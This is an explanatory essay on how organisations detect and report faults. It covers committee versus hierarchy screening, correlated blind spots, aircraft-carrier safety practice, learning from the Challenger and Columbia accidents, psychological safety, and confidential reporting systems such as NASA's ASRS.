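| Any one | 9.7 | 268 | 8.4 | 184 |

With three independent judgements, acting when any two report a fault, instead of requiring all three, adds about six false alarms for each extra fault caught. Relaxing the rule again, to any one, adds about 127 for each further fault caught. If a false alarm takes an afternoon to check, 127 afternoons of checking are worthwhile to catch a fault that could kill someone, but not to catch a sticky switch.

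The any-one rule also produces 278 alarms, of which fewer than 4% are real, and whoever receives them may soon stop reading them. It therefore needs a triage step, in which somebody checks each alarm before the organisation acts on it. If the reviewer confirms 95% of real faults and lets through 5% of false alarms, the organisation catches about 9 faults with 13 false alarms. That is more faults and fewer false alarms than under the two-out-of-three rule. But if the reviewer is no better than the people raising the alarms, the organisation catches about 7 faults with 27 false alarms, and the two-out-of-three rule would work better. Triage is worth having when the reviewer has more time, skill or data than the reporters, such as access to the returns from forty workshops.

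The same logic explains why real organisations seldom use a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes research by Christensen and Knudsen on intermediate structures, which can reach combinations of the two errors that neither pure form can, but must consult more people.

### Shared blind spots

The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that the three people always judge independently. In half the cases they now reach a single verdict together, with the accuracy of one person, and in the other half they judge separately. Detection under the any-one rule falls from 97% to about 84%. Under the unanimity rule, false alarms rise from 1 to 50, because a unanimous verdict often reflects only one judgement.

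Adding reviewers who often share the group's judgement barely improves detection. A fourth reviewer who shares it half the time raises the detection rate from 83.7% to 84.6%, and even a thousand such reviewers would not raise it above 85%. A fourth reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise it to about 95%.

At the kettle company, three laboratory engineers who trust the same handle test will all miss a plastic that softens in steam. A repair technician may be the most useful person to add, even if they are a worse engineer than the other three, because they see kettles that people have boiled every day for six months. For the same reason, a second department adds little independent judgement if it reads only the first department's summary.

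The problem also arises when AI systems check each other's work. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's model to groups of AI systems that decide, for example, whether to accept a piece of code. Several copies of one model would be an extreme case of reviewers with a common background.

### The case for a chain of command

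A hierarchy produces few false alarms and requires few examinations. Each manager examines only the cases passed on by the one below, so most sound cases are examined only once. In the worked example, a chain of three people would carry out about 1,120 examinations. If each case instead went from person to person until somebody raised an alarm, the three would carry out about 2,700, and a committee in which everyone examines every case would need 3,000.

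A chain of command can also act faster than a committee, so a plant manager who smells gas should act without taking a vote. Sah and Stiglitz calculated that if each of n people needs r minutes to explain what they know, a committee takes nr minutes when everyone listens at once and n(n − 1)r when people have to talk in pairs. For ten people who need five minutes each, that is 50 minutes as a group or seven and a half hours in pairs.

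Confidentiality is another advantage of a chain of command. When a software company learns of a security hole, each additional person who knows about it before it is fixed could leak it to an attacker. But the same secrecy also protects managers from embarrassment, and it's hard for outsiders to tell which purpose it is serving.

A chain of command can also make clear who is responsible, but only if one person decides. If eight people sign a proposal, each can blame the other seven. Sah and Stiglitz mention this as a common criticism of bureaucracies, where collective decisions make it difficult to reward or punish individuals.

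People may also adjust their standards to the structure they work in. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a screener in a hierarchy can be more lenient because someone will check the decision again. A firm in a polyarchy has to be stricter because its approval is final and other firms have already rejected some of the proposals it sees. If standards are fixed, a larger share of bad proposals favours the hierarchy. But when Sah and Stiglitz let the screeners choose their standards, in an example with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the proposals were good. So the fact that real faults are rare is not enough to justify a chain of command.

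For warnings, the model implies that junior staff in a tall hierarchy should pass on anything doubtful and let their superiors screen more strictly. Upward distortion reverses this, because fear makes the people at the bottom screen most strictly. The upper levels of review are then of little use.

A chain of command mostly helps with deciding and acting, and an organisation can keep those advantages without relying on one to notice problems. It can let anyone raise an alarm and still leave one person in charge of the response.

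### Aircraft carriers

US Navy aircraft carriers combine a chain of command with independent judgements about safety. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two carriers through training and across the Pacific. The ships often ran on formal orders, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying at once if something was wrong. Superiors might review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not penalise a sailor for being mistaken, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

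The rule suits the flight deck because danger develops too quickly for a message to go up the ranks and back. False alarms also do little harm, since a needless halt usually wastes only minutes, while a missed hazard can destroy an aircraft and kill its crew.

On an aircraft carrier, cables stop each aircraft as it lands, and separate teams in different compartments set four engines by hand to match its weight. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if the setting is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Because the teams work independently, only a mistake in the control tower could make all four settings wrong together. As many as a dozen people around the ship also listen to the settings and react to anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the USS Enterprise, requiring about a million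 settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error.

Frequent crew changes probably helped too. Young officers arrived with new ideas and argued with long-serving chiefs, and Rochlin and colleagues thought this kept people re-examining procedures that a more settled crew would have taken for granted.

The Navy was much less open about a ship's readiness. Rochlin and colleagues called it a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the problem was severe. One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money and had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. Nobody could stop a deployment as easily as any sailor could stop a landing, presumably because stopping a deployment is expensive and embarrasses senior people.

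These observations come from a few ships, with no comparison group. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations, and that flight operations do not necessarily represent the rest of a carrier, let alone the Navy. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy also introduced angled decks, a new optical landing system and radar control after the Second World War, so the figures can't show how much the sailors' authority contributed.

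### High reliability and normal accidents

Rochlin and his colleagues helped found the study of high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work every day with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions this school considers important: leaders put safety first, people close to a danger have the authority to respond, several independent channels can carry a warning or a decision, and staff train constantly and learn from accidents.

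The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and leaves no time to work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because the potential for them lies in the system's design more than in anyone's negligence.

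Perrow also argued that unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling calls for drilled, centrally planned responses. He doubted that an organisation could provide both. The carriers are the best evidence against him, because their crews switched between strict rank and an almost flat organisation as the task required.

The two schools are difficult to test against each other. Decades without a disaster may be the result of skill or luck, and after an accident the optimists can always say that the organisation was not highly reliable after all. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons, which looked like a strong case for the optimists. He found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives, which the absence of disasters had hidden.

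Extra observers are much less useful when the established routine is wrong, or when the system is so new that nobody knows what normal looks like. The listeners on an aircraft carrier are useful because they notice departures from a routine they know extremely well. At Chernobyl, ten more operators with the same instructions would have pressed the same button. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue more generally that the findings about high-reliability organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

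### When extra checks make things worse

Sagan later went further and argued that redundancy, the use of backups and duplicate checks, can itself reduce safety. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) was a response to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways in which this could backfire:

- A common-mode error disables all the components at once. Each additional guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, just as each additional engine on an aircraft is another that might catch fire and destroy it.
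- Social shirking occurs when people take less care because they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation occurs when people feel safer and take more risks.

Shirking is the problem most relevant to warnings. In the worked example, one careful person catches 70% of faults. Three people who can each raise an alarm catch fewer faults than that if sharing the work lowers each person's detection rate below about 33%.

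In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that something similar happened to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews that missed a set of switches apparently installed upside down. He thinks fewer reviewers might have found the fault. But a shared blind spot would explain the failure just as well. The remedy would then be a reviewer who works from different evidence, whereas the remedy for shirking is fewer reviewers with clearer duties.

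Whether adding people helps depends on how much each addition reduces the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, adding guards no longer made the force useless. With a 5% reduction, a larger force quickly became almost completely effective.

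Bunn also noted that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, an employee who would not raise a problem alone may do so if two colleagues have also noticed it.

The simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported Sagan's concerns about common-mode errors and shirking. In the model, overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether they are coherent, not how strong the effects are in real organisations.

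When Bunn wrote, there was no public data on how the size of a guard force affected its performance. He proposed comparing guard forces of different sizes in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already had to undergo. A company could test its reviewers similarly by planting known faults and recording who finds each one. If three reviewers keep missing the same faults, a fourth from the same department will probably miss them too.

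## Do organisations learn from accidents and near misses?

If a rocket explodes during launch, no manager can leave it out of a monthly summary. News of an accident is therefore less likely to be blocked than an ordinary warning. Organisations usually investigate accidents, but this does not necessarily mean they have fewer afterwards.

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews the research and groups the influences on learning under three conditions. Opportunity is having information about failures and time to analyse it, motivation is the willingness to act on that information, and ability is having the skills and knowledge to do so. In Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think*, Kristina Dahlin adds that the effects of the conditions multiply, so an organisation that entirely lacks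 one of them learns nothing. On this account, a hospital with excellent records and skilled analysts will not improve if its managers are unwilling to act on what the analysts find.

Industries differ greatly in how much their safety has improved. Dahlin and colleagues report that the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, so they conclude only that hospitals have improved little or not at all.

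### Learning rates after failure

Researchers usually measure learning by whether failures become less likely as experience accumulates. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, treating experience of success and of failure separately. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while successes brought little measurable improvement.

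Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months. Lessons from failures may last longer partly because people write them down. Few organisations write a report on why a launch succeeded, but a failed launch leads to an investigation and new procedures, which remain when staff leave.

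Failed launches are expensive and public, so every launch organisation has a strong motive to study them, whereas a nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may be the only person who knows about it. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers accept that organisations in other settings may also learn from success.

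Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, examined the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. Baum and Dahlin suggest that managers close to their target refine what they already do, while managers far from it search more widely. However, accident costs are a noisy measure, because the same derailment costs much more if the train is carrying chemicals.

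*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that US airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates, even after controlling for the number and severity of those accidents. The study covered 310 airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. For example, two mechanical faults and one pilot error score 0.64, while one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error score 1.10.

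An airline executive described two accidents his company had within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace the drive covers on the engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep departures on time. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might have blamed the pilots and looked no further. Such explanations are common. In *The Complexity of Failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) cite an analysis in which 96% of investigated US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 were attributed largely to the flight crew.

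The airlines that benefited from accidents with varied causes were mainly specialists, which fly one or a few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved through other airlines' experience and better technology instead. One possible reason is that a company with an already complicated operation may struggle to make sense of complicated accidents.

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who performed 6,516 heart bypass operations between 1999 and 2009 with a new technique that does not stop the heart. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and adjusted for patients' health and for fixed differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

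| Earlier experience | Change in outcomes per standard deviation | Change in the odds of death per earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's own failures | 76% worse | 19% higher |
| The surgeon's own successes | 46% better | 0.7% lower |
| Failures of colleagues at the same hospital | 37.5% better | 3.5% lower |

On these estimates, a surgeon needed about 24 successful operations to offset the effect of one death. Colleagues' successes had no clear effect, and the effect of their failures was only weakly significant (p < 0.10). KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivation. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, so they see nothing to change, but blame other people's failures on what those people did. Surgeons with more past successes learned more from their own failures, perhaps because they felt less threatened or understood the operation better.

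The data record deaths and operations but not what the surgeons thought, so this explanation is an inference. Earlier deaths would also have been followed by more deaths if a surgeon's skill was declining, or if the surgeon had begun to accept sicker patients than the records showed. The review by Dahlin and colleagues cites this study as evidence that surgeons' own failures improved their later results, which is the reverse of the study's main finding.

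### A flaw in the standard method

Some of the apparent learning in this literature may be a statistical artefact. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) criticise the common practice of predicting the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures, and list all four of these studies as examples of the approach or a close variant.

A machine that fails at random once in a hundred attempts and never improves can still appear to learn from its failures if its attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Each completed group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because that failure moves the machine into the next group. The failure therefore always comes when the group's running total of successes is highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. But the machine's overall failure rate isn't rising, so the calculation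 can offset this apparent effect only if each past failure appears to make the next one less likely.

A second problem is that running totals drift instead of varying around a stable average, so the usual tests produce significant results too often. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random outcomes, and most showed statistically significant "learning".

Bennett and Snyder then applied the standard method to US liver transplants, counting a death within a day of the operation as a failure. Transplant centres appeared to learn from these deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones. When they analysed 111,719 transplants from 1989 to 2011 with a method that avoids the flaw, they found little sign of learning. If anything, a death raised the chance of a death in the next operation by about 0.8 percentage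 points, on a base of roughly 1.2%.

This test could have missed slow learning. It looked at the previous ten transplants, about three months' worth on average, and a centre might need a year to change its procedures. Bennett and Snyder also did not re-run the earlier studies, and they present their result as a reason for caution rather than a refutation. The journal Strategy Science gave the article its 2026 best-paper award. The awards committee went further than the article and argued that, without the proposed remedies, qualitative studies are more informative than these large-sample studies.

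The criticism weakens some of the four studies more than others. Madsen and Desai's finding that failures help and successes do not is the most doubtful, because the flaw produces that same pattern, although letting old experience fade in the model may reduce the problem. The flaw cannot easily explain the opposite result for surgeons, whose own failures seemed to make them worse. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only accidents from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend.

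### Learning from rare events

Even with a perfect method, it is hard to learn from accidents when there are almost none to count. When the space shuttle Challenger took off on its last flight on 28 January 1986, NASA had flown shuttles 24 times without losing one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The safe flights were therefore weak evidence about who was right, and were statistically compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

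James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that an organisation with few events to learn from can learn more from each one by examining it in greater detail and from several points of view. It can also study events that almost happened, or imagine ones that could have. But a detailed story about a single event can convince everyone in the organisation and still be wrong.

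Airlines have used several of these methods. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and regulators pool data from many companies, which reveals patterns that no single airline has enough accidents to detect. Smaller events add a great deal of information because they are more common. Haunschild and Sullivan report that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996.

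### Why near misses reassure people

Organisations can learn about a danger from a near miss without anyone being hurt, but March, Sproull and Tamuz pointed out that a near miss can be interpreted in two ways. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that it nearly had a disaster or that its pilots are good at avoiding disasters.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in 2008 that people tend to treat near misses as successes. In one experiment, students and people who worked in the space industry judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft because he was short of time. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager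 about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the loss, although his decisions were the same each time.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable storm, knowing that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about its past. The first group felt more comfortable with the 40% risk, although they did not think the figure was wrong.

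Survival can justify some reassurance, but usually not this much. A rover with a 40% risk per storm would survive three storms 22% of the time, so surviving three is weak evidence that the risk is lower than stated. The decisions were also imaginary, and someone responsible for a real rover might have been more careful.

Dahlin and colleagues call a good outcome from a bad process a spurious success. Spurious successes weaken an organisation's motivation to learn, because there seems to be nothing to fix, and make its records misleading, because it records a faulty procedure as one that worked. In later experiments about hurricanes, however, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the account of a near miss made clear how close the event had come to causing damage. Incident reports are therefore more useful when they describe what would have happened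 with slightly worse luck.

### Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage on the second flight, in November 1981, and on several later flights. In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a very cold night, with the joints at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and had the worst gas leak past a ring so far. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the problem could kill a crew.

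On 27 January 1986 the forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching at any temperature below 53 degrees. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, and the senior officials who gave final approval never learned that it had objected. The next morning a joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

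The engineers were right but argued their case badly. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which included a warm flight as well as the coldest, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees or colder, but on only three of twenty warmer flights. NASA had the information it needed, but nobody had combined it. In Dahlin's terms, NASA had the opportunity to learn but lacked the ability to use it.

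The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described a gradual process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal. Each time engineers found a damaged O-ring, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. Slightly worse damage on a later flight was only a small step beyond what they had already accepted. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

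This explains why NASA accepted damage for years better than it explains the evening before the launch, when engineers did not regard launching in freezing weather as normal. Vaughan argues that their objections failed because NASA's culture required numbers, and they had mostly a strong suspicion and a few data points. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have solved the problem, because their successors would have followed the same rules and drawn the same conclusions.

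### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not cause another accident. This was a single-loop correction, since it fixed the part without changing how the agency decided what was safe. The shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss. A run that long would happen about 42% of the time even if the risk were still 1 in 100 per flight, but it looked like proof that the programme was safe.

Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the vehicle, which the design rules did not allow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable photographs. NASA came to treat it as a maintenance matter, because crews always returned and technicians could repair the damage. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers allowed flights to continue while staff looked for the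 cause, and the deadline for that work slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers' computer analysis relied on a model that its makers had tested only on pieces hundreds of times smaller. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. Strategy+business reports that the investigation drew on 30,000 documents and more than 200 interviews, and produced 29 recommendations. The same fault on Atlantis had received very little of this attention because that mission had counted as a success.

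The board concluded that the practices behind the Challenger accident had returned. As before, managers showed too little concern about departures from expected performance and were under pressure to keep to a schedule, and the safety staff were silent. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Vaughan helped the board compare the two accidents, which may have encouraged it to interpret the Columbia accident through her theory of Challenger. But the recorded decisions about foam fit the theory closely.

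Several things weakened the earlier reforms. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff at its centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade before 2003, and NASA moved much of the work to a contractor. Managers also had a fixed date for completing the core of the International Space Station, which left little room for delays. NASA may also have forgotten some of what it had learned. At the rate Madsen and Desai estimated, only about 14% of its learning from 1986 would have remained by 2003.

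### The problem of hindsight

Both stories are easier to follow than the events were at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as having been more likely than those who were not told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Similarly, investigators who know that a wing failed will find the memo about the wing and think its importance was obvious.

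People who study disasters are also much less likely to read the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers raised doubts about many of them. Judging whether managers were unreasonable to discount a warning about foam requires knowing how many equally serious warnings turned out to be wrong. Accounts of disasters rarely include that number. Thiokol's charts had the same flaw, because they showed the flights with damage and left out the others.

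The objection that critics are judging with hindsight defends some decisions better than others. Grounding the shuttle over every doubtful part would have ended the programme, and someone who did not know the outcome could have defended continuing to fly after Atlantis. The failure to photograph Columbia's wing is harder to defend. Taking the pictures would have cost little compared with losing a shuttle, and managers did not have to believe the engineers to think the wing was worth checking.

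## What gets people inside an organisation to report problems?

The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing asked for them, but many employees who notice a problem tell nobody. Their employer can count only the reports it receives, so a fall in the count may mean that less is going wrong or that people have stopped reporting problems.

### Why good hospital units reported more errors

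In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Contrary to Edmondson's expectation, units whose members rated the nurse manager more highly had more errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain this.

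Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal their errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports rose strongly with the quality of the manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.79). The correlation was much weaker for errors that chart review also found (0.31), and harm that involved no error was unrelated to leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

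Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes how the units differed. In punitive units, managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from close to zero to about 0.95. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected.

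The number of reported errors is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%. The first ward reports 16 errors and the second reports 10. A hospital that rewards low counts will therefore reward the more dangerous ward, and staff on the safer ward will learn to report less.

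An independent check can show whether a rise in reports comes from more errors or from staff reporting a larger share of them. If reviewers find 50 errors in a sample of charts and staff had reported 10 of them, staff are reporting about 20%. If the reviewers find 50 again the next year and staff had reported 25, the reporting rate has risen to 50% and the wards are probably no more dangerous than before. This only works for errors that leave a trace in the charts.

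Good leadership can both raise and lower the number of errors staff report. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study by Hannes Leroy and colleagues of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors to their head nurse, while teams with more psychological safety reported more. Both qualities were stronger where head nurses' actions matched their words about safety.

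### Psychological safety and performance

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) gave researchers a way to measure how open a unit is. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, asking whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She distinguished psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close team may avoid disagreeing with each other.

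In Edmondson's survey, teams with more psychological safety said they did more to learn, such as asking for feedback and talking about errors (a correlation of 0.80). The correlation was 0.60 when managers outside the team rated its learning, which is more convincing because a cheerful team may rate itself highly on everything. These managers also rated the performance of psychologically safe teams more highly, but the link disappeared once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account. This fits her theory that psychological safety improves performance by helping a team to learn. But the survey measured teams at only one point in time, and success may also make a team feel safe.

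Later research has found that psychological safety is linked more weakly to performance than to learning. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples and estimated that a team's psychological safety correlated at 0.52 with learning and 0.29 with performance. The latter means that psychological safety accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance between teams.

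Even this may overstate the link. Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected took their two measurements from different sources. Among individuals, the correlation with performance was 0.40 when someone rated the performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure such as course results. The link was also much stronger in published studies than in unpublished ones. Among teams, the results showed no clear difference between subjective and objective measures.

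The link between psychological safety and learning also depends on the type of work, since a team that packs identical boxes has less to discuss. *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough* (Sanner and Bunderson, 2015) pooled 51 studies and found correlations of about 0.65 in work that was more complex or creative than average, and between 0.34 and 0.39 in simpler work.

Psychological safety may distract people if nobody expects results from them. In *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, Higgins and colleagues (2022) followed 545 New York City schools for three years. The schools most likely to meet their federal test targets combined relatively low psychological safety with a strong sense of accountability. Higgins and colleagues suggest that teachers who feel safe but not accountable may spend their time complaining. But these schools still scored 2.6 out of 4 for psychological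 safety, so the study doesn't show what happens when staff are frightened. Test results are also a poor measure of whether a school finds its own mistakes.

None of these outcomes directly shows whether an organisation fixed a reported fault. They support psychological safety as a way to get people talking, particularly about uncertain work, but do not show that it is enough.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

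A manager who wants a more open team has to change how people treat each other, which is slow and depends on the manager. American aviation instead changed who receives the reports.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. The pilots took the controller's approach clearance to mean that they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, and the aircraft flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly missed the same high ground. They reported this to United's internal safety programme, which warned United's pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

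The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and works as follows:

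1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what happened on a form, and gives a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. At least two analysts, who have long experience in aviation, read the report and look for urgent hazards. They can telephone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also removes other details that could identify the people involved.
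4. If the hazard needs prompt attention, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA cannot order it to act.
5. Analysts put a selection of the reports into a public database. A monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, passes lessons on to pilots, often in the reporters' own words.

The system is confidential but not anonymous. NASA briefly knows who the reporter is, so an analyst can ask for missing details, such as which taxiway sign was confusing or what the controller's exact words were. An anonymous report that lacks such a detail is often useless because nobody can ask the reporter for it.

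People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA cannot use their reports as evidence against them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

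ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently roughly 100,000 a year. These figures don't measure how often a problem occurs. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to file if a controller noticed, because the report offers protection. Several people may report the same event, while others report nothing. The total has also grown partly because airlines' own reporting programmes now forward reports electronically. To measure how common a problem is, an airline needs data that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report, such as data from flight recorders. The reports are better for explaining why the crew acted as they did.

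Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because air travel became safer for many reasons at once. Denmark provides better evidence that protecting reporters brings in more reports. In 2001 it passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for reporting incidents, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Incidents cannot have increased that much, so controllers must have been reporting a larger share of them. But the law also made reporting compulsory and fined people who failed to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

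A good reporting channel does not guarantee that the people who hear a concern will act on it. After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a similar confidential system for its own staff, and it was available when foam hit Columbia. But the engineers who wanted photographs of the shuttle had already found people to ask, and those people turned them down.

### Corporate hotlines

Most large companies have a hotline, which is a telephone line or web form that lets employees report misconduct without going through their supervisor. An outside contractor often runs it and passes reports to the company's lawyers, compliance staff or directors. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 American law required the audit committees of listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting.

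Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that companies with more hotline reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and to pay less in fines and settlements. They used more than a million reports from American public companies that were customers of NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in reports went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. These results suggest that a high number of reports, which may worry a board, does not necessarily mean that wrongdoing is widespread.

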